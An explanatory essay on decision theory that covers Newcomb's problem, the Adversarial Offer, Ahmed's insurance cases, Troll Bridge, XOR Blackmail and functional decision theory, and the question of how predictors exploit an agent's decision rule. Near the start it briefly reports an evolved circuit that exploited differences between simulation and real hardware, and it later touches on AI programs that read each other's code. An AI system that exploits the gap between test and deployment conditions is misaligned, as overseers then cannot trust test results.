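# How Adversarial Environments Exploit Decision-Making Agents: Troll Bridge and Related Problems

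## What it means for an environment to exploit an agent

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Much of it concerns decision rules, which are procedures for turning someone's beliefs and desires into a choice. The leading rules mostly agree with each other and with common sense in everyday cases. But such a rule can fail badly in a situation that someone designed with it in mind, and decision theorists disagree about what these failures show.

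A shopper who always buys whatever has the largest discount does reasonably well in honest shops. But a shopkeeper who learns of the habit can raise a price on Monday, cut it on Tuesday, and still charge more than last week. The shopper applies the rule correctly in both cases, but the rule relies on the discounts being real.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the related worry that good results under test conditions do not justify high confidence in an AI system. It cites a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, described by Bird and Layzell in 2002. The algorithm would have evolved an oscillator on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the circuit tracks into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. This happened without anyone trying to fool the program, whereas an adversary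 deliberately looks for such differences between test and real conditions.

### Agents, environments and predictors

An agent here is anything that chooses between actions by a rule, whether a person, a program or an idealised reasoner. Its environment is everything outside its choice, including other agents, that determines how well each action turns out. An environment exploits an agent when it creates a situation in which the agent's own rule leads it to a foreseeable, avoidable loss. This excludes bad luck and losses that every available action would have brought.

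Textbook models treat the agent as separate from its environment and acting on it from outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about the problems that arise when the agent is a physical part of the world. Other parts of the world can then hold information about how the agent decides. A predictor is a part of the environment, not necessarily a hostile one, that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast.

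A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might face. "Pay the ransom" is an act, while "pay if the threat looks real, otherwise refuse" is a simple policy. The distinction matters because a predictor can respond to what an agent would do in a situation, even if that situation then never occurs.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. Any agent that compares its options relies on such claims. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic program is only ever going to select one action, so to rate the others, it has to describe a world in which it does something that it doesn't do. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, borrows a precise method from statistics, which represents the world as a list of equations, one per variable, replaces the equation for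 the act with the chosen action, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Much of the disagreement over predictors is about whether a forecast of the act should stay the same or change when the act is changed in this way.

### Two rules and Newcomb's problem

Under both leading rules, an agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. The rules differ in which probability they use. Here, a is an action, o is an outcome and U(o) is the worth of that outcome. The probabilities already reflect whatever the agent has observed.

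Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT): value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

P(o | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of the outcome given the news that the agent does a. An EDT agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting the act directly, by cutting the links between the act and its causes and then recomputing only its effects. A CDT agent picks the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed everything the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also gives a version by the philosopher David Lewis, in which the agent averages over hypotheses K about what depends causally on the act. The value of a is Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where P(K) stays the same whichever act the agent chooses.

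The two rules usually agree. Studying for an exam both raises the chance of passing and is evidence that you will pass, so both rules favour it. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In the same way, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it foresaw one-boxing, and has then left. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has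 been right 99% of the time. The agent knows how the boxes were filled and how accurate the predictor has been.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the forecast:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

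It takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and gives "full" some probability p that the act cannot change:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. If it knows itself well enough to foresee this, it will set p at 0.01, which makes the expected values $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. It then expects to leave with little, but still sees no way to do better at this point.

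The conflict arises even when the predictor is imperfect. Neal (2026), who argues for CDT, calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The general threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so it is only 0.55 when the prizes are in a ratio of one to ten. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal is probably right to doubt that, since many later authors defend one-boxing with predictors well short of perfect.

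Sjölander argues that, even given the gap between $990,000 and $11,000, nobody can say which rule performs better without first stating a measure of performance. His own measure is how rich a whole population would become if a policy-maker taught it one decision theory. Suppose that teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The CDT population ends up richer if the increase is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one (0.001 here), and the EDT population does if it is larger. The ranking of the two rules therefore depends on what the predictor knows about the agent. CDT would come out $1,000 ahead against a predictor who goes only by age, sex and education, because that predictor would not notice what the policy-maker had taught, but it loses heavily against one who can detect the rule itself.

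### Four kinds of failure

Newcomb's problem is not a good example of exploitation. Nobody profits from the two-boxer, who walks out with at least $1,000. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- Earning less than another agent would: in Newcomb's problem a CDT agent averages $11,000 where an EDT agent averages $990,000.
- A voluntary loss in expectation, which the agent accepts although it could have walked away losing nothing: in the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised, a CDT agent pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents on average.
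- A guaranteed loss, or Dutch book, from a set of deals that are each acceptable to the agent: in a two-day version of the same offer, a CDT agent pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes, though refusing on both days would cost nothing.
- Refusing a safe gain: in *Troll Bridge*, a post in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent talks itself out of crossing a sound bridge and settles for a payoff of 0 in place of 10.

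Earning less is the weakest of these charges, because it can be made against any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule is terrible, but it beats every other in a world where a predictor pays exactly the people who follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that one can always favour a theory by paying agents simply for using it. They add that such payments give no general way to make an agent lose money when it is free to decline and keep what it had.

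Voluntary losses also matter in practice, because they give other people a reason to exploit the agent. If CDT agents will pay more for boxes than the boxes are worth, somebody has a reason to sell them boxes. A wrong answer in Newcomb's problem may matter little by comparison, since few people will ever meet a predictor who hands out millions. A Dutch book is also harder to explain away than an expected loss, because EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate expectations, and a certain loss doesn't depend on which calculation is right.

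In *Troll Bridge*, Demski considers it an outright mistake for an agent that weighs probabilities to refuse to cross the bridge even with almost nothing at risk. He does not fault an agent that acts only on proofs for refusing, because the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, which such an agent cannot prove. He objects instead to that agent's certainty that crossing would end in disaster.

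### What an adversary may know

The easiest information to obtain about an agent is a record of its past behaviour. Most people who play rock-paper-scissors fall into patterns, and Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that exploits these patterns by comparing a player's earlier moves with data from other players. By October 2020, the program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds, with about 161 wins for every 100 losses.

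A predictor who has never met the agent can base its forecast on the agent's category. Neal describes one who sorts people into groups, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will make the choice that has been more common in their group. This can beat chance without exotic technology, but an agent who knows the method may be able to work out the forecast in advance. Neal takes an example from Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can infer before she decides that the opaque box is empty. An EDT agent would then take both boxes too, so the rules no longer conflict.

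Source code is far more powerful, because the output of a deterministic program depends only on its code and input. An adversary who has both can run a copy to find out what the program will do, without understanding why. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the point to any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since an atom-by-atom copy would in principle make the same choice. Copying a person this way remains far out of reach. Neal thinks that near-perfect forecasts of a person would require simulating the person's thoughts. He argues that if a faithful simulation is itself conscious, someone who faces the boxes cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy. Even CDT then favours taking one box, because the copy's choice helps to determine what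 goes in.

Exact prediction requires that the program finish running. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs that read each other's code, therefore admits only programs that halt against every opponent. Two programs that each simulate the other can recurse forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a remedy in which a program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs are paired, the chain of simulations eventually stops, after about a hundred levels on average if ε is 0.01.

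The agent must also not see the forecast before it acts. Neal notes that if both boxes are transparent, a contrary person can take one box when the million is missing and both when it is there, which makes any forecast about that person wrong.

An agent can also avoid exploitation by randomising, at least in theory, because an adversary with a perfect copy of the agent still cannot predict a fair coin. Nozick ruled this out in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal finds the restriction unmotivated. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, so an adversary can penalise the agent for making it.

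For some agents, the code also shows which proofs they accept. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that search for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate, and then act on the result. An adversary who knows an agent's proof system can predict its choice and can also design payoffs that refer to that system, so that the agent finds a valid proof against the action it should have taken. Troll Bridge works this way, and the adversary doesn't need to give the agent any false information.

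Most real cases lie between ignorance and full access. Duclaux and colleagues give the examples of a deployed AI model that outsiders can query without seeing its weights, and agents that know only that they come from the same model family. They represent such partial knowledge as a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. Partial knowledge can be enough to create a Newcomb-like problem. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an AI system may already face one if its programmers can foresee its choices with 90% accuracy.

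### Where the fault lies

Researchers hold at least five views about what is at fault when an agent fails in one of these ways. Oesterheld and Conitzer blame the agent's decision rule, and regard a voluntary loss as devastating for orthodox CDT. Soares and Fallenstein see promise in agents that choose whole policies instead of single acts. Demski uses Troll Bridge to argue that the trouble lies in how agents reason about actions they will not take. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that two-boxing is rational even though one-boxers leave richer, which puts the fault in the environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) belongs to a research programme that looks for agents with guaranteed performance across a whole class of environments, including hostile ones.

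## The view that an agent which volunteers for a loss has a faulty rule

A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can argue that the opaque box was already empty, so a one-boxer in the same position would have left with nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that pointing to the one-boxers' winnings has never settled the debate, and they look instead for a voluntary loss, which this defence doesn't cover. Newcomb's problem doesn't provide one, because a CDT agent who expects the opaque box to be empty will pay at most $1,000 to play, so nobody can overcharge it.

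### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if she expected him to buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cares only about his average winnings. For now, he has no coin or other source of chance that she can't predict.

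| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A buyer finds $3 in the box he takes only if the seller predicted his choice incorrectly, which happens a quarter of the time. The seller's average profit per sale is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An EDT agent does the same calculation and declines to buy.

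A CDT agent treats yesterday's prediction as fixed, so he estimates how likely each box is to be full regardless of what he does now. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, respectively, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted no purchase, so that p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1.

Probability that box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂

Probability that box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

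Sum of the two: 1 + p₀

The buyer's probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so he must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to hold $3. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys a box.

Whatever the buyer believes about the seller's prediction, at least one box looks profitable to him. Suppose he thinks he is the sort of person who takes box 1, and gives 90% probability to her having predicted that. Box 2 then looks at least 90% likely to be full, with an expected profit of at least $1.70, so he chooses box 2 instead. If he then suspects that she predicted the switch, box 1 becomes attractive again. He can keep changing his mind indefinitely without ever concluding that he should buy neither box.

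After the buyer has paid, he can use his own choice as evidence, and he then agrees with the seller that his box is 75% likely to be empty. He could have predicted before paying the dollar that he would regret the purchase.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by giving the buyer an extra choice before the purchase. If he could instead pay a small fee to undo the purchase afterwards, a buyer who knows the rules might foresee doing so and never buy. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer knows all of this, and on Monday he cannot commit to what he will do on Tuesday.

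On Monday a CDT buyer treats his Tuesday choice like any other uncertain fact. He knows he will buy some box, and that people who buy boxes from this seller lose 25 cents on average. Losing 20 cents is better than that, so he pays the 20 cents. If he had refused on both days, he would have lost nothing.

The trouble comes from the prospect of the Tuesday purchase, not from Monday's reasoning. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if he knew that he would be following CDT on Tuesday. The seller hopes the buyer refuses to pay on Monday, since she expects to make 25 cents on Tuesday. Some philosophers might object that this isn't a proper Dutch book, because the bookmaker should not know more than the customer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over sealed, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer.

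### How accurate the seller must be

The seller needs hardly any skill at prediction. A CDT buyer is sure to take one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing which one. If she can predict any better than that, she can make money by adjusting the prize.

Let her accuracy be ½ + ε. The prize must be more than $2, so that a 50% chance of winning it is worth more than the $1 price, and less than $2 / (1 − 2ε), so that the box the buyer picks is worth less than $1 on average. At 55% accuracy, ε is 0.05 and the prize must lie between $2.00 and about $2.22. If she chooses $2.10, the buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, so he buys. The box he takes is full only 45% of the time, so it is worth 94.5 cents on average, and she gains 5.5 cents per sale. With the original $3 prize, she would lose 35 cents per sale at this accuracy, and she would need to be right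 more than two thirds of the time to profit.

### Why a coin doesn't fully protect the buyer

If the buyer picks his box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, and she has prepared no countermeasure, he has at least a half chance of finding $3 and gains at least 50 cents on average. But a CDT agent never expects a coin toss to do better than choosing a box himself, so he will consider tossing one only when the two boxes look exactly equal. Even then he may break ties another way, such as by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet, and the seller can exploit that. She can also remove the tie, for example by always putting an extra cent in box 1.

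The same reluctance appears in a story by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, retold in the blog post *Dicing with death*. Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in that city. For a small fee, you can toss a coin to choose the city, and Death can't predict how it will land. Tossing it cuts your chance of dying from nearly 100% to 50%. But a CDT agent who is completely undecided already thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so he sees no reason to pay.

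Some CDT agents toss a coin when they are indifferent. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the seller penalises this by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, the penalty can backfire. A buyer who thinks she expects a toss will conclude that both boxes are probably empty, buy nothing, and lose nothing. The penalty works better if she can watch him choose and remove the money when she sees a coin. Tossing then causes the box to be empty, which CDT takes into account, so the buyer goes back to picking a box himself. If she can't watch, she can raise the prizes according to how likely he thinks it is that both boxes are empty, so that one box still seems worth more than $1, but this requires her to know his beliefs as well as his habits. A coin therefore protects a buyer who is disposed to use it and can do so unobserved.

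### Ahmed's insurance case

Every loss so far has depended on someone who predicts the buyer. Psycho Insurance, a case in Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), also uses a predictor, but the same payoffs can produce a loss without one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) gives a version, from a later manuscript of Ahmed's, that replaces the predictor with a gene.

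In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless unless you carry a certain genetic lesion. Over three quarters of smokers carry it, while over three quarters of people who don't smoke are free of it. Smoking is worth $1 to people without the lesion and -$1 to people with it. Not smoking is worth $0 to everyone. After you choose, but before you learn whether you have the lesion, somebody offers you a bet. You win $0.50 if you smoked and have the lesion, or if you didn't smoke and don't have it. Otherwise you lose $1.50.

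| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Smoke, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't smoke, but bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

The bet breaks even at 75%. If the chance of a match is q, the bet is worth 0.5q − 1.5(1 − q), or 2q − 1.5, which is positive when q is above 0.75. CDT and EDT agents both take it, because the bet cannot influence the lesion and the decision about smoking has already been made, so it counts as ordinary evidence.

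Suppose a CDT agent starts out thinking that he probably doesn't have the lesion, and considers one choice at a time. He smokes because smoking looks good to him, then realises that he probably does have the lesion and takes the bet as insurance. He loses 50 cents whether or not he has the lesion. An agent who sees the bet coming avoids this loss, but he loses if he starts out thinking that he probably has the lesion. He then expects to lose more than 50 cents by abstaining and betting, so he smokes and takes the certain loss. Casper can't be right to describe this agent as treating the case as a single choice among the four rows, because an agent who could pick a row would never pick the top one when the bottom one pays $0 for certain. This second loss requires an agent who can foresee his later bet but can't prevent it.

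The agent in this story loses because his act is correlated with something he can't change, not because anyone simulates him or reads his code. But the correlation must still hold for him in particular after he has considered his own urges. If he has already learned from a craving everything his behaviour could reveal about his genes, then smoking gives him no further evidence, and he has no reason to take the bet.

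In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz answers the original version, which has the same payoffs, but with pressing a button in the role of smoking and a predicted press in the role of the lesion. The loss depends on the agent being more than 50% confident that the predictor expected a press. Schwarz says that this confidence should change as the agent deliberates, since an agent who becomes convinced that he won't press should also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this. Deliberation could then settle on pressing, with a loss of 50 cents; on not pressing, with an expected gain of 50 cents; or on perfect indecision, worth $0. Schwarz thinks that a CDT agent should settle on the best of these, so the agent doesn't press and takes the bet, as an EDT agent would. This avoids the sure loss, but only for causal theorists who accept the extra rule about where deliberation should settle.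 Schwarz takes the case as a reason to accept that rule.

### Can a causal theorist accept the loss?

Some causal theorists would reply that such predictors are unfair or cannot exist, and so blame the environment. Others can accept the set-up but deny that losing money in it is irrational, for instance because they doubt that Dutch books show anything about rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments, and that it would be odd to accept such arguments there but reject them here.

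A better defence of the Monday payment is that rational agents often evaluate the same choice differently at different times. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined him, a CDT agent will pay to commit himself to one-boxing. Afterwards he takes both boxes, and few decision theorists criticise him for this. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent will pay to commit himself to one-boxing before he looks, but will take both boxes once he has looked. But the CDT agent's view changes because he has lost his influence over the contents, and the EDT agent's changes because his choice is no longer evidence about them. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer's view changes only because the choice has become a present one.

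Schwarz thinks this alone can justify a change of view. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses another of Ahmed's cases, Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if an almost infallible predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent then has to bet on whether the prediction was correct. Backing the prediction wins $25 or loses $75, and betting against it wins $75 or loses $25. A CDT agent who foresees that he will back the prediction may well take one box and expect $125. Yet taking both boxes and betting against the prediction would have paid $50 more, whatever the predictor had predicted. Schwarz replies that the agent could never choose that combination. At each moment the agent controls only his present act, and he should treat his later acts like those of another person. Similarly, two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by staying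 silent, but neither could have brought that about alone.

This is persuasive for Newcomb Insurance, where the agent expects to leave richer than he came. It is less persuasive for the man who pays 20 cents to restrain himself. The buyer on Monday and the buyer on Tuesday both want the same bank balance to go up, unlike the two prisoners, who want different things. Schwarz makes much the same point elsewhere, when he rejects the idea that one person's successive choices can ruin him the way selfish villagers ruin a common pasture.

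Causal theorists can also try to show that EDT agents do no better. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which the agent sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the agent's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. The agent wins the big prize of 400 if the coin lands heads, he announces "Up" and the demon guesses tails. An EDT agent says "Up" for heads and "Down" for tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and he averages 42. An agent who follows a recent causal theory by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow always says "Up", so the demon has to guess at random, and this agent averages 127. If the big prize were less than 60, the EDT agent would average more, although neither agent's choices would change. Weatherson concludes that we can't tell which theory is right by comparing average earnings. That seems correct,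 but the EDT agent in his game still makes money. He earns less than he might have, but he hasn't paid for anything he could have declined for free.

A case by Ian Wells, which Weatherson also discusses, is closer to the Monday payment. In the first of two rounds, an EDT agent pays to limit his later options because he knows that in the second round he would do something that looks bad to him now. Ahmed objects that the comparison with CDT is unfair because each agent knows which rule he will use later, so the two start with different evidence. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also start with different expectations about the opaque box, so this objection would also defeat the usual complaint against CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) generalises the problem. Under the assumptions about belief on which these charges depend, every decision theory that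 satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent over time in a similar way.

If that is right, CDT agents are not the only ones who would pay to restrain themselves, and the Monday payment is weaker evidence against CDT than it first appears. Oesterheld and Conitzer also urge caution about cases with several decisions. But their original offer involves only one decision, and none of these arguments explains why anyone should buy the box.

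### Choices that stay best once made

In *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), which replies directly to the opt-out case, Schwarz says he can't see any appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He blames that verdict on the assumption that a CDT agent must rate his options by the beliefs he held before he started to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which a choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best at the moment of choosing, when the agent knows what he is about to do.

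An act passes the test if it is still the best one by CDT's standards, given what you would believe about the boxes if you knew you would choose it. Only two-boxing passes in Newcomb's problem, and no act passes in the Adversarial Offer. If you know that you will buy one box, the other is probably full and you would rather have that. If you know that you will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and you should buy one.

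When no act passes, Schwarz says the agent should remain in a state of indecision that no definite choice would improve on. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, she can only guess, so the buyer profits on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an EDT agent. The indecision then works like a coin flip that the seller can't predict, which isn't available to a deterministic program whose code the seller has.

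Schwarz also considers an agent who can foresee the outcome. Even indecision is then unstable, and he falls back on the intuition that buying nothing is better than buying a box. Most people will share this intuition, but it doesn't follow from his rule. He also allows that rationality might neither require nor forbid any of the options. Paying the 20 cents would then make sense for an agent who expects to act foolishly on Tuesday.

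Some losing choices also pass the test. Schwarz discusses one, again due to Gallow. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a circle. The agent takes one and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one round. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose he takes A. If he expects to swap, he concludes that she predicted he would end up with B, so A holds the debt and B is empty, and swapping saves him $100 for a $60 fee. If he expects to keep A, he concludes that A is empty and B holds $100, so swapping gains him $100 for the same fee. Swapping is therefore the only ratifiable choice. The CDT agent swaps and is probably $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps A and breaks even.

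Schwarz finds this more worrying than the Adversarial Offer. He answers that the game is harder on CDT agents. If the predictor expects an EDT agent and a CDT agent both to start with box A, the EDT agent gets an empty box and the CDT agent gets a debt. He may be right, but the defence now relies on a claim about the environment and no longer on ratifiability.

### Planning ahead

A CDT agent might instead follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday if he could. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. The agent compares whole plans, and buying nothing without paying to opt out saves him 20 cents, so he never takes the sure loss. The one-day version has no earlier day on which he could have committed to a plan, so he still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

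It's also unclear how far back the agent should look. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday he would have liked to commit to one-boxing, so on one reading of policy-CDT he one-boxes on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision he would have taken both boxes, and it is hard to see why such an unrelated decision should matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that if the buyer's wife shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, and she is the one who gets the Monday offer, it isn't obvious whose plan either of them should follow.

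### Revising the causal rule

There are several causal theories, so a loss that refutes one may not affect another. Causal theorists agree that an agent should take an act that is better whatever the predictor did, but Weatherson finds four published answers to what he should do when each of two acts would be best if the predictor had foreseen it. The agent might compare only the two outcomes in which the predictor is right, as an EDT agent would, add up each act's payoffs over both predictions and compare the totals, regard either act as permissible, or let his initial expectations about his own choice decide. In Ahmed's button case, with the later bet included, he should not press according to the first answer, but under the second, pressing and not pressing both total −$1.

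Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that causal theorists appeal to a dislike of risk. The paper is about the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider it the closest relative of their own case, though it involves no expected loss of money. In their case, a cautious enough buyer would turn down a half chance of $3 for $1. This makes the seller's job harder but not impossible, because a more accurate seller can afford a bigger prize. At 90% accuracy, she could put $9 in the boxes and still make an average of 10 cents per sale, and the buyer would see at least a half chance of winning $9 for $1.

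Oesterheld and Conitzer make the more promising suggestion of dropping the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. He could consider several sets of probabilities, one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judge each option by whichever set is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad buys, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better under every set. But he also turns down two bets when he is certain that at least one of them will win, which some philosophers consider irrational. If the seller is harmless and he has no idea how she filled the boxes, he passes up chances to win $3 for $1.

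Other revisions have similar problems. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed, who elsewhere argues for EDT, defends CDT against a popular type of counterexample, in which an act probably causes the best outcome but is evidence that it will cause the worst. Many philosophers think that CDT gives the wrong answer there and needs revising. Ahmed argues that if their intuition is right, then in another case an agent must have intransitive preferences, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C, which Ahmed considers untenable. If the agent also prefers C to A, he can be exploited, because he will pay a little for each swap and end up where he began.

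The remaining option is to give up two-boxing altogether. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* leans toward this option, and uses a different series of bets to argue that causal and evidential expectations should coincide. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't insist on EDT as the replacement. Several other one-boxing theories also decline the boxes, and were developed partly in response to EDT's own failures.

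## The view that agents should choose policies instead of single acts

EDT agents turn down the Adversarial Offer, but a predictor can get money from them with a truthful letter. Yudkowsky and Soares call this case XOR Blackmail, after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule. For simplicity, assume that he never predicts wrongly.

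Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, the rule implies that there are no termites, so she expects to lose $1,000. If she refuses, it implies that there are termites, so she expects to lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

Defenders of EDT often reply to such cases that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from her act. This reply has some force in Ahmed's smoking case, but it doesn't help here, because an agent who knows that she is the paying type still takes refusal to mean that there are termites. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she stops paying only if she gives paying a probability of zero, and then EDT cannot evaluate paying.

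The mistake is easier to see if she compares whole policies before any letter arrives. Assume a 1% chance of termites.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

A policy of paying costs the agent $990 more on average than a policy of refusing. Her policy affects when she gets a letter, but not how likely she is to have termites. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also conclude that refusing is better, but their formula includes the $1,000 payment even when payers have termites and so receive no letter. This would raise payers' average loss to $11,000.

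Soares and Fallenstein describe a stock-market version in which a researcher demands $100 million from an AI trading system over a rumoured scandal. The scandal has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost the system $150 million if it were. On average, a system that pays loses $100.2 million and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

### Choosing after the facts are known

A CDT agent refuses to pay for the letter, because paying can't affect the termites. But CDT and EDT agents both give in to a more ordinary threat called Mechanical Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has a program that would publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once she starts it, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want to hurt herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When the program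 is already running, the victim must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program, which she wouldn't have done to a victim who was sure to refuse.

Something similar happens without any threat in counterfactual mugging, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit to Vladimir Nesov. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $1. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. (Demski and his co-authors use stakes ten times as large.) Before the toss, the two policies have these average values:

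Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

Refuse on tails: $0

Once the coin has landed tails, a CDT or EDT agent expects to gain nothing by paying her dollar, so she keeps it. Before the toss, she would have chosen to commit to paying. Nobody profits from her refusal, so she only earns less than another agent would, whereas the blackmail victim loses money.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

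Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) as a rule that handles all these cases. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks: "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" If F is her decision function and x is what she has observed, the formula looks much like the one for CDT:

FDT: value of a = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

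A CDT agent imagines changing her physical act and its effects, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function and everything that depends on that output, including an accurate forecast of it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. In XOR Blackmail, the forecast depends on the agent's function in this way but the termites don't, so an FDT agent refuses to pay.

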